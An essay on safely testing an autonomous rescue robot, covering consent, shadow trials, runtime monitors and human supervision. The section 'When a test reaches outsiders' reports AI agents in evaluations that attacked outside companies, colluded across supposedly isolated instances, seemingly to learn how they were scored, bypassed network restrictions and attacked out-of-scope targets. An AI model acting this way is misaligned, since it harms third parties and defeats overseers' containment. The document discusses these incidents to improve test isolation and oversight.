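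Van de Poel does not require individual consent from everyone exposed, since a single neighbor could then veto a test that a whole city wants. This seems sensible, but withdrawing is still difficult or impossible. A neighbor can withdraw from a test next door only by leaving home, and a casualty under the rubble cannot leave at all. The robot's developer also cannot exclude vulnerable people, because the mission exists to help casualties. The developer has to give them extra protection and make sure that they are the ones who benefit.

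The best argument for testing early is that delay also leads to deaths. Kalra and Groves, in the RAND Corporation's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modeled, allowing the cars earlier saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands. The same reasoning applies to the rescue robot. If it saved one additional person in every 50 missions and went on 1,000 missions a year, a two-year delay would result in 40 more deaths. Those deaths would not appear in incident reports, so an authority that counts only accidents will tend to be too cautious.

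However, the tests are supposed to establish the estimate of one life per 50 missions, and before them the developer can do little more than hope it is right. RAND's comparison starts with cars that are already safer than human drivers, and nobody can assume the same of a robot on its first mission.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not settle who may be put at risk. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She had not agreed to take part in the test, and she did not benefit from anything Uber learned from it. Doctors may not enroll an unwilling patient in a study just because the results would save a hundred others. The US emergency exception to informed consent also requires a prospect of direct benefit to the patients in the study, however useful the results might be to later patients.

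The public already accepts risks like these. Learner drivers practice on public roads without each pedestrian's consent, so requiring everyone's consent to a robot test would be asking too much. But a learner has insurance and an instructor, and drives under rules made by a government that voters can replace. Testing a robot on the public is comparable only if it has similar safeguards, including compensation that does not depend on proving which part of the software failed.

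Much of the disagreement disappears when the person who bears the risk also stands to benefit. A casualty whom no rescuer can reach may die without the robot, so a substantial risk of injury can be reasonable. A casualty whom a crew could carry out safely has much less to gain, and a neighbor has almost nothing to gain from that mission. The program should therefore limit the risk to each group separately, with the strictest limits for people who get no benefit. If it considered only net lives saved, it could accept a neighbor's death because the robot rescued three casualties.

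### When a test reaches outsiders

All these safeguards depend on the testers knowing whom the test can reach. In 2026, several evaluations of software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, turned out to have reached outside companies.

The largest known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a large group of its agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation probably attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the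 evaluation was scored. The evaluation had therefore failed to isolate the agents from one another and from an outside company.

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The explanation was that the evaluations had been set up incorrectly. Harmful software from one of the models ran on 15 systems. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

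Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. But on September 20, an agent in another OpenAI training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a much broader pause for its most capable models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A pause limits further harm while engineers look for the cause, but the September incident is a good reason to test a repaired boundary before relying on it.

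The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulation before its release. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked it to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were switched off for the test, so the public version might behave this way more or less often. Still, the result shows why testers should not rely on an instruction to stay within the test. A full simulation was the right place to find this out, because no real company was affected.

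The rescue robot has a radio, receives maps over a network and sends reports to people who act on them. Before a test, its developer should list every outside connection and remove those the test doesn't need. Equipment that the robot's software cannot change should block the remaining connections or restrict them to approved uses. Someone who did not design these barriers should try to get a message through them. During the test, the testers should monitor traffic from outside the system as well as read the robot's own logs.

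Outsiders also need a way to stop the test. The ambulance dispatcher, for example, should be able to recognize a drill message and have a number to call if one arrives. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

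## Running the system without letting it act

A rescue robot can make shadow decisions, which are logged but not carried out, at real emergencies long before anyone trusts it to treat or move a casualty. This tests its decisions in real buildings, with real dust and injured people, without letting a bad decision hurt anyone.

Carmakers and hospitals already test this way. Porter and colleagues compare their shadow decisions with Tesla's "shadow testing", in which a car's software makes decisions while a human drives. In medicine, this is usually called a silent trial, because the staff treating the patients don't see the model's predictions.

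### Making and recording a shadow decision

The developer first freezes the software. Porter and colleagues advise the Department of Defense not to pursue systems that keep learning during operations, because any change may make the system worse and testers would never finish retesting. The developer can save new experiences for the next scheduled retraining instead. The freeze should also cover the software that prepares the inputs, such as the program that compresses camera images.

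Engineers then let the system make decisions but disconnect it from the parts that would carry them out. *EDGAR* (2023) describes a research car with a mode in which the sensors and computers run while electronically separated from the steering, brakes and accelerator. This is safer than blocking its actions in software. The rescue robot has to drive through the building to see anything, so engineers would leave its wheels connected and disconnect only the motors that grip and lift.

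The robot must also propose an action before it can see what the human does. If its camera shows a medic reaching for a tourniquet, a proposal to apply one is very weak evidence that the robot would have chosen it without seeing the medic. The log should therefore record the exact time of each proposal, and evaluators should set aside any made after the medic began to act. The medic must not see the robot's proposals, or agreement between the two will be weaker evidence.

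Keeping the medic uninformed becomes hard to defend if the robot detects severe bleeding that the medic has missed. A second medic, who isn't treating anyone, could watch the proposals and warn the first if the video confirms an immediate danger to life. Evaluators would still score the robot's proposal, but they would have to use the decision the first medic had made before the warning.

An observer's notes cannot replace the robot's own recordings. Porter and colleagues point out that writing down the conditions and the response at every test point would overwhelm the available staff. Even on a small scale, human descriptions leave out too much. An observer might write "dusty stairwell, casualty on the left" on two occasions when the robot received quite different images and made different decisions. The robot would then appear to behave at random, even if it always responded the same way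 to the same input. Observers also cannot see the steps between input and decision, such as whether the software ever classified the shape on the stairs as a person.

Porter and colleagues recommend recording many internal signals at first, along with the inputs and decisions, because nobody yet knows which signals matter. Testers can record fewer later, but they should be able to switch signals back on after an accident or an update. They also need to protect the recordings during transfer and storage, because an enemy with access might work out how a military system makes decisions or alter the recordings to corrupt the evaluation. Spying is less of a concern for a rescue robot, but its developer has an interest in the results, so an independent body should hold a copy of the recordings.

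### Scoring the decisions

Evaluators can check some shadow decisions by waiting to see what happens. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran a model for six months to predict how long children admitted to its heart services would stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the hospital stored the predictions for 1,052 admissions out of clinicians' sight, and researchers compared them with the actual lengths of stay. Evaluators could likewise compare the robot's report that a room is empty with what the crew finds when it searches the room.

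Many decisions have no such answer, so testers often use a human's choice as the reference. *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes how shadow mode in cars compares the software with the human driver. But several actions may be right. In *Verisimilar Percept Sequences Tests for Autonomous Driving Intelligent Agent Assessment*, Watanabe and Wolf (2018) note that when an obstacle ahead suddenly stops, braking and changing lanes are both acceptable. They prefer to look for violations of safety or traffic rules. A difference between the robot and the medic is therefore a reason to examine the case, because either may be wrong.

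The examiners should not know whether a proposal came from the machine or a person, since some will distrust a machine and others will defer to it. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, Streiffer, Press and colleagues (2026) had ten clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania review 80 past patient visits each. For each visit, the reviewer saw one list of diagnoses and orders for tests or referrals, drawn at random from either of two versions of a model or from the clinicians who had seen the patient. The reviewers marked every item they disagreed with and everything they thought was missing. For diagnoses, the numbers of objections to the models and to the clinicians were equivalent to within one per visit. For orders, the study could not establish equivalence. A single score covering both diagnoses and orders would have hidden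 this difference.

Sending reviewers only the cases where the AI and the human disagree takes less of the reviewers' time. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* (Alomari, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's triage of 138 patients at a hospital in Riyadh with that of emergency physicians. In the 21 cases where they differed, a senior consultant assessed the patient without seeing either rating. Nobody checked the cases where ChatGPT and the physician agreed.

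Suppose the rescue robot makes 2,000 shadow triage decisions, of which 60 differ from the medic's. Reviewers see both ratings for those 60 in the same format and in random order, and they judge 12 of the robot's to be dangerous, or 0.6% of all its decisions. The 1,940 decisions that matched the medic's look fine, but the robot and the medic may have made the same mistake in some of them. For example, both might have rated a quiet man as stable because his internal bleeding didn't show.

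The reviewers therefore draw 200 of the agreements at random and find no dangerous errors. At 95% confidence, the error rate among the agreements could still be as high as about 1.5% (a later section derives this figure), or about 29 undetected errors. With the 12 known errors, the total could be 41, or about 2% of all decisions, which is more than three times the original figure.

The shared errors don't matter if the authority only wants to know whether the robot is worse than the medic, because they count equally against both. Reviewers can compare the robot's 12 dangerous ratings with the number of the medic's 60 ratings that they called dangerous. But if the robot is going to work under a medic's supervision, the shared errors are the most worrying kind. A medic may well catch the 12, having rated those casualties differently, but is unlikely to catch a mistake that he or she would also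 have made.

A larger audit would help. One reviewer could check the remaining 1,740 agreements in 145 hours, at five minutes each. That seems a modest amount of work to do before a robot's ratings start to influence who gets treated first. The audit would be impossible if the robot recorded only disagreements, as some cars do.

Reviewers also need better information than the medic had, or they may repeat the medic's mistake. *High Time for Pathology AI* suggests agreement among several experts, additional tests, or patients' later outcomes as possible reference standards for AI in diagnosis. For the quiet man, the reference could be the hospital scan. Reviewers could first judge the robot's decision on the information available at the time, then judge it again using the hospital record, because it would be unfair to call a decision careless over facts nobody could have known in the rubble.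 The first judgment helps engineers find bad reasoning, and the second shows how many casualties the robot would have put in danger.

They should agree on what counts as dangerous before seeing any cases. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 review, found that the tools rated between 2% and 17.2% of cases as less urgent than they were. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since the study with the lowest figure counted only errors that could cause harm. A developer who could choose the definition afterwards could make the same robot look several times safer.

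### What silent trials have found

Medicine has the best published numbers on shadow running. They support using silent trials to find faults, but they are weaker evidence that a system that does well in a silent trial will also do well in live use.

The clearest success is *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022), a Toronto study of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. The model's score was the probability that it would rank an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On past patients, the model scored 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 new kidney examinations, it scored 0.50, because it flagged every one as obstructed.

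The researchers first suspected that differences in the patients had lowered the score, since the new patients were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the score rose to 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of data, and it scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. In a live trial, the original version's errors could have sent healthy infants for invasive tests.

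Silent running also reveals practical problems. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, another 2026 review, recommends using this stage to measure missing data, delays and the number of alerts. A rescue robot that assesses injuries well could still be useless if it called for a medic forty times an hour. Results like these can also be used as evidence for letting a system operate. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS team that used shadow mode to test software that checks chest X-rays. The team reviewed the output afterwards and used the findings to configure the software and prepare its safety case. Local managers could approve the evaluation because it didn't change anyone's care.

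Good accuracy in a silent trial doesn't guarantee that anyone will benefit. *From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicted which patients at the University Hospital of Zurich would miss their MRI appointments. On the measure used in Toronto, the model scored 0.65 on past appointments and 0.61 in a 13-month silent trial of 5,882 new ones. These scores were modest but better than chance, so the hospital began phoning patients who were predicted to miss their appointments. Over nine months, 21.9% of the 274 patients assigned to a call missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of 460 similar patients who weren't called.

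The trial was small enough to have missed a reduction of several percentage points. But the main difficulty was that the silent trial could not measure whether a phone call would change what patients did. Staff reached only 158 of the 274. Those who answered missed fewer appointments than those who didn't (18.4% compared with 26.7%), though people who answer the phone may also be more reliable about appointments. The mix of patients was also changing, with prostate examinations rising from 2–3% of appointments in the training data to nearly 10% by the end of the live trial, so even the accuracy measured in the silent trial would hold only for a limited time.

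A more encouraging case comes from Boston, where Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built a system that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. They scored it on a scale that penalizes both misses and false alarms, with 1 as a perfect result. It scored 0.92 at detecting current side effects in old notes and 0.72 during three months of silent running on 884 new ones. (The second figure also covers how severe the side effects were and what caused them, so the drop may look larger than it was.)

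The system nevertheless helped people in a later experiment. Seventeen research staff reviewed 20 notes, half of them with the system's suggestions, which cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242. Staff also got all of a note's labels right more often with the suggestions. A system with a disappointing silent score may therefore still be useful if people check its work. But the experiment used a fixed set of notes, and nobody's treatment depended on it. Reviewers with suggestions also agreed with one another far more, but their severity grades were not significantly more accurate overall. People who start from the same suggestion may agree even when it is wrong.

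*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* argues that once a prediction triggers an action, the model becomes part of a treatment, and researchers have to test whether patients do better with it, ideally in a randomized trial. Frequent agreement between the staff and the model may mean that the staff rely on it appropriately or too much. A silent trial can't show which, because the staff never see the model's advice.

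### Decisions without consequences

The main limit of shadow running is that the system never deals with the results of its own actions. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) describes the normal loop, in which the system observes its surroundings, acts, and then observes how its action changed them. In shadow running, a human acts instead, so the system's next observation follows from what the human did.

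Suppose the robot's steering software makes it drift left by one centimeter per second. While the software runs in shadow, an operator drives and keeps the robot in the middle of the landing. Each command the software proposes differs only trivially from the operator's, so reviewers would pass every one. If the software were steering, the robot would be 40 centimeters off course after 40 seconds, perhaps with one wheel over the stairs. It would also be looking down a stairwell from an angle that did not occur in training or in the shadow run.

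A calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a mission consists of 100 decisions, and the robot gets 1% of them wrong in familiar situations. In shadow running, the crew's actions keep bringing it back to familiar situations, so evaluators count one error per mission on average. Now suppose that when the robot acts for itself, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later decision is wrong as well. Decision *t* is then right only if the robot also got every earlier decision right, so the probability that it is right is 0.99<sup>*t*</sup>. Adding these probabilities over the mission gives an average of about 63 right decisions and 37 wrong ones.

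A real robot would probably recover from some errors, and many errors have no lasting effect. But a robot that always recovers and one that never does would both have one error per mission in the shadow log. More shadow missions would give a more precise estimate of the 1% error rate, but would not reveal whether a robot can recover.

Testers also can't find out how an untaken action would have ended. Say the robot proposed a tourniquet, the medic used a pressure bandage, and the man kept his leg. The tourniquet might have worked just as well, or he might have lost the leg. Outcomes can also make a correct assessment look wrong. If the robot rates a woman as close to death and the medic saves her, her survival isn't evidence that the rating was wrong. Kwong and colleagues' reference standard also depended on human decisions, since they counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually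 had surgery for it.

Agreement with experts is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* compared an app with emergency clinicians who couldn't see its ratings. The app seldom rated patients as less urgent than the clinicians did, but the researchers caution that this is not direct evidence of safety because they did not track the patients' outcomes.

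Testers have two partial remedies. *AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation, a family of methods that use past records to estimate the results of choices that people did not make. One common method gives extra weight to cases in which the human did what the system would have done. If some medics use tourniquets for a certain wound and others use bandages, their results give some evidence about the treatment the robot would choose. If no medic would do what the robot proposes, the method has no cases to use, and those are the proposals that most need checking. Testers can also replay a recorded scene in a simulator, as they may after a supervisor intervenes, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

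Finally, humans choose which situations the system encounters, as they do for a reconnaissance aircraft. An incident commander may keep everyone, including the robot, out of the most unstable part of a building. A medic lights the wound and clears away the clothing, so the robot assesses an injury it could not have exposed by itself. The Riyadh study excluded patients in cardiac arrest because they needed immediate treatment, but a triage system would have to recognize them too. Two thousand shadow decisions may therefore include almost none of the cases that would worry a medic most. Evaluators should count decisions separately for each type of case that matters, such as those involving darkness, heavy dust, children or unconscious casualties, and stage exercises with actors or dummies to fill the gaps.

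### Which capabilities shadow decisions can clear

Shadow decisions are most convincing for a single judgment that a person can check before anything happens, particularly if the correct answer becomes known later regardless of what the robot proposed. They are least convincing when the robot has to act continuously and respond to the effects of its own actions. Most of the rescue robot's capabilities involve both kinds of task.

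| Capability | What shadow decisions can test | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Search the building | Which room to enter next | Driving over rubble that shifts under the robot |
| Report casualties | Whether the robot finds the people the crew finds | Whether the crew searches less carefully once it sees the reports |
| Assess injuries | Whether ratings match expert reviews and hospital diagnoses | Whether a medic who sees a wrong rating will still correct it |
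| Deliver supplies | What to bring, and to whom | Getting there, and how the casualty reacts |
| Apply a tourniquet | Whether the casualty needs one, and where it should go | Tightening it on a moving limb, and noticing if it slips |
| Move people | Whether to move someone, and by which route | Almost everything after the robot takes hold |

An authority could reasonably let the robot report casualties and assess injuries under supervision, based mainly on shadow decisions, if reviewers have audited the agreements and the log includes enough difficult cases. For the first missions, the medic should rate each casualty before seeing the robot's rating, to keep the medic's judgment independent while the crew learns how the reports affect its work.

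Delivering supplies and applying tourniquets also need physical tests. Shadow mode can show that the robot can choose the right position for a tourniquet, but the robot also has to show that it can tighten one, first on an artificial limb that bleeds and jerks, and then on volunteers as far as that is safe. Before the authority permits the robot to apply tourniquets, it could let the robot recommend a tourniquet and its position and have a rescuer apply it.

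Bad shadow decisions are enough reason to refuse a robot permission to move people, but good ones are not enough to grant it. If the robot repeatedly proposes dragging casualties whom medics want to keep still, there is no reason to test its grip on anyone. If its proposals are sound, it still has to learn what happens when a frightened person twists in its arms, first with dummies and actors and eventually with a casualty whom no one else can reach.

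## Letting the system act under supervision

When the rescue robot first treats or moves a real casualty, a human or automated supervisor must be able to stop it before a mistake does lasting harm. Shadow runs don't need this safeguard because the robot's decisions are only logged. Once the robot acts, the casualty's safety depends partly on what the supervisor can see, how fast the supervisor can react, and whether the robot follows the supervisor's commands.

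### Who can stop the robot

| Arrangement | Time | Visibility | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human approves each action | The task must be able to wait for an answer | The proposed action and the casualty | The robot does nothing without a yes |
| A supervisor on the spot | Enough to notice, decide and act | A direct view of the robot and its surroundings | A stop control that the robot's software cannot block |
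| A remote supervisor | The same, plus the delay on the link | Only what the cameras and sensors send | A stop command that gets through, and a preset action if the link fails |
| A runtime monitor | Often a fraction of a second | Measurements that reveal when the robot reaches a limit | Control of the motors ahead of the main software |
| A combination | Enough for whichever must act first | A suitable view for each | A rule for disagreements |

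Suppose a driverless car is traveling at 15 meters per second (54 kilometers per hour), and its supervisor needs 2.5 seconds to notice a problem and take over. The car covers 15 × 2.5 = 37.5 meters before it begins to brake. Braking at 7 meters per second squared takes another 15² / (2 × 7) ≈ 16 meters, so the supervisor can't stop the car before it hits an obstacle that first appears less than about 54 meters ahead. If the supervisor is remote, and the delays in the video and the command add up to half a second, the car travels another 7.5 meters.

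The rescue robot moves far more slowly, but some of its tasks are also urgent. A medic can look at the video and approve a tourniquet in ten seconds, and most bleeding casualties can wait that long. Approval works poorly for moving people, because the medic would be approving only the start of the move, not the hundreds of small corrections of grip and balance that follow. Medics may also check proposals less closely after approving dozens of sound ones.

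A supervisor on site has the best view but often can't be there because the building is too dangerous for people, which is the main reason to send the robot. A remote supervisor may lose the radio link behind concrete. A runtime monitor doesn't have human lapses in attention, but it responds only to what it can measure. It can detect that the robot is pulling too hard on a man's arm, but not that he has just said his neck hurts. Porter and colleagues suggest that a human operator can stand in for the monitor when an early version of a system lacks one, but only for tasks that people can meaningfully oversee.

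For most of its tasks, the robot probably needs both a monitor for force, tilt and speed, and a medic who watches the casualty. A sensible rule is that either can stop the robot, but only the medic can let it continue.

### How a runtime monitor works

The US Air Force has used a runtime monitor to test autonomous aircraft since before 2020. The monitor is part of TACE (Testing of Autonomy in Complex Environments), software from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Thuloweit's *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test* explains that TACE sits between the computer that makes the decisions and the autopilot that flies the aircraft. It can therefore block a command before the aircraft carries it out.

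Before a test, the test director sets the limits and chooses a response to each violation. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) describes ten test scenarios at Edwards Air Force Base that covered four kinds of violation. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft, leave its permitted airspace, exceed one of its own limits, such as its maximum bank angle, or lose its radio link.

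*Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* (Lowman and Van Besien, 2017) describes what happens when an aircraft crosses the boundary of the test area. The monitor detects the crossing by comparing the aircraft's position with the boundary. It disconnects the autonomous software and switches on a simple path planner, which flies the aircraft back inside. The monitor then switches off the planner, and the aircraft circles until the monitor reconnects the autonomous software. In live tests, the director first decides whether to resume, change the scenario or stop.

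If another aircraft comes too close while an aircraft is flying home, the planner's direct route may lead to a collision. An experimental version of the monitor therefore recalculates which problem is more urgent as the situation changes. In a simulation, the aircraft avoided the other one before flying home. If the safest state is out of reach, this version of the monitor chooses the best reachable one.

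The monitor can have faults of its own. In an early simulation, the aircraft entered a condition that matched none of the monitor's defined states, and it drifted with nothing in control. Lowman and Van Besien proposed proving mathematically that every monitor always has at least one valid state and can reach a safe one. Lutz and colleagues ran the monitor and the autonomous software on separate processors, so that a crash in one would not disable the other. They also kept the aircraft's ordinary radio control as a required backup.

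The limits must allow for delay. The experimental monitor checked the aircraft's state about once a second. In that time, an aircraft flying at 30 knots covers about 15 meters, and one flying at 250 knots covers about 129 meters. A boundary that is safe for the slow aircraft could therefore be much too close to a populated area for the fast one. The Air Force tested TACE at both speeds in 2019, starting with the slow aircraft, according to Casem's *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*.

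The most direct test of the monitor took place later at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. King's *First autonomous flight advances AI proving ground forward* reports that testers programmed the autonomous software to leave its airspace. Each time the aircraft was about to cross the boundary, the monitor took over and sent it to a safe point. This was a good way to test the monitor, because otherwise the aircraft might never have triggered it. But the five flights lasted only 2.7 hours in total and could not show whether the testers had chosen the right limits.

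The Department of Defense guidebook calls it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time. An airspace boundary can be drawn on a map, but a safe pulling force for the rescue robot depends on the casualty's injuries, which the robot may have assessed wrongly. A monitor that relies on the same assessment will then allow a dangerous pull. Setting the limit for the most fragile casualty the robot might plausibly meet would be safer, but the robot would then be unable to move some people.

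### When there is no safe way to stop

TACE has an easy fallback because an aircraft with enough fuel can circle over empty ground while people work out what went wrong. A surgical robot that has just cut an artery can't safely wait, and neither can a rescue robot carrying someone down a staircase.

If the rescue robot freezes, it may leave the woman it is carrying hanging by a broken leg under a ceiling that is about to fall, and block the stairs for everyone else. Setting her down could be just as bad on a steep slope or in rising water. Going back means taking her through the same dangers again, perhaps with a damaged robot. The least bad choice changes from one step to the next, so an emergency stop that always does the same thing won't work for the whole move.

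Designers can shorten the periods when the robot has no good fallback. They could divide the route into stretches between places where the robot can set a person down, and forbid it to start a stretch unless it has enough power to finish. If the robot moved at 30 centimeters per second and these places were three meters apart, it would never be more than ten seconds from the next one. Brakes that lock when the power fails would keep the arms from dropping the person. Testers should trigger the fallback at many points along the route with a weighted dummy, including just after the robot lifts it, when the load is least stable.

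There may still be a few seconds when stopping, continuing and going back could each seriously injure the casualty. Even an attentive supervisor can't help then, which is another reason to have the system attempt the task only when no crew can reach the casualty in time.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber put a human operator in its self-driving test cars as a fallback. One of these cars, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road with her bicycle on the evening of March 18, 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera that faced the operator.

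| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
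| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as standing still or moving along the next lane.

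Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car traveled about 19 meters during that second, and the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began. By the end of the delay, the car could no longer avoid the crash within Uber's braking limit, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

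The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software drove, so a single human driver had to take its place. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on and no response from the driver. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked at a steady speed in a straight line, so the real system might have done worse.

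While the car was moving on public roads, that person spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the center console. Her phone was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the road where the car hit Herzberg 23 minutes later. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the death. The car was traveling at 20 meters per second and was 74 meters from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. If the operator had taken 2.5 seconds to react from that moment and then braked as hard as the road allowed, the car would have traveled 50 meters before braking and another 22 while braking, stopping about two meters short. Steering or slowing down might have worked even later, since Herzberg was still walking. The NTSB also found that an attentive operator would probably have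 had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

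Uber could have detected the problem earlier, because it had a camera on every operator, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, while companies such as Cruise used two, according to Fortune (2019). The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Given so many uneventful drives, it is not surprising that an operator expected nothing to happen. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began to monitor operators' attention in real time, and made the Volvo's emergency braking available while its own software drove.

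### Why people stop watching

Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at watching for rare events. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed submarines late in their watches. He had volunteers watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour.

Reliable automation makes the problem worse. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught about a third of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability alternated between high and low. Volunteers whose only job was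 to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures. A supervisor should therefore have no other work, such as filling in reports or operating a second robot.

An operator who is watching the road can still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 76 people supervised a highly reliable car on a test track for about half an hour. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in its path, and 21 of them hit it even though they were looking at it. Some had come to expect the car to deal with it. A camera that tracks the operator's gaze would have helped in Tempe, but it would not have detected this mistake.

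Testers can measure a supervisor's attention by planting errors. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends an interface that lets testers alter sensor readings and inject software faults. During exercises with dummies, testers could occasionally make the rescue robot reach for the wrong limb or head for an unsafe staircase, and record how often and how quickly the medic stopped it. If the medic's reactions slow after 25 minutes, the shift should end before then. Planted errors also give supervisors a reason to keep looking, because the machine no longer seems perfect.

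### The X-62A and its safety pilots

The X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that other software can fly it, is a more encouraging case. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force used it to test air combat software trained through machine learning. Testing began in simulation, where one program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in August 2020. In December 2022, programs of this kind first flew the real aircraft, against simulated opponents. A test official said the team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulations.

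In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the team began with defensive maneuvers, moved on to offensive ones, and finally let the two aircraft fly at each other nose to nose. They came within 2,000 feet (610 meters) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the software at any time, but DARPA reports that they never needed to during the dogfights.

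If the aircraft approached each other at 1,200 miles per hour, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision at that distance. A pilot who needed 2.5 seconds to take over would have been too late. Safety pilots in such a test therefore have to act as soon as an aircraft breaks a rule about distance or altitude, and the rules need enough margin to give them time to take over. In one respect, their job is much easier than the Uber operator's was, because a dogfight is short and intense, and they know exactly when it will begin and expect trouble.

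The program made 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Changing software this quickly is a good way to improve it, and the safety pilots let the program try new versions soon. But because the software changed so much, a flight in December is weak evidence of how reliable the September version was. DARPA's statement that the pilots never intervened also applies only to the dogfights.

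Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while software flew it. The Air Force has also been preparing to test more aircraft through VENOM, a project to turn F-16s at Eglin into flying test beds for increasingly autonomous missions (King). The first of these F-16s arrived in April 2024.

### How to count interventions

An intervention protects people but prevents testers from seeing what would have happened without it. If a medic stops the rescue robot as it reaches for a man's injured arm, the robot might have broken the arm, or it might have stopped by itself a moment later. Testers will overestimate the robot's safety if they count such missions as successes and underestimate it if they count every intervention as an injury.

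Intervention rates on their own are easy to misread. *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* cites Waymo's average of 48,000 kilometers between disengagements in 2020. A company could double a figure like this by improving its software, by choosing easier roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before they take over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

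The testers should agree on some rules before the first mission:

- **Log every intervention**, whether by a person or a runtime monitor, along with what the robot was about to do.
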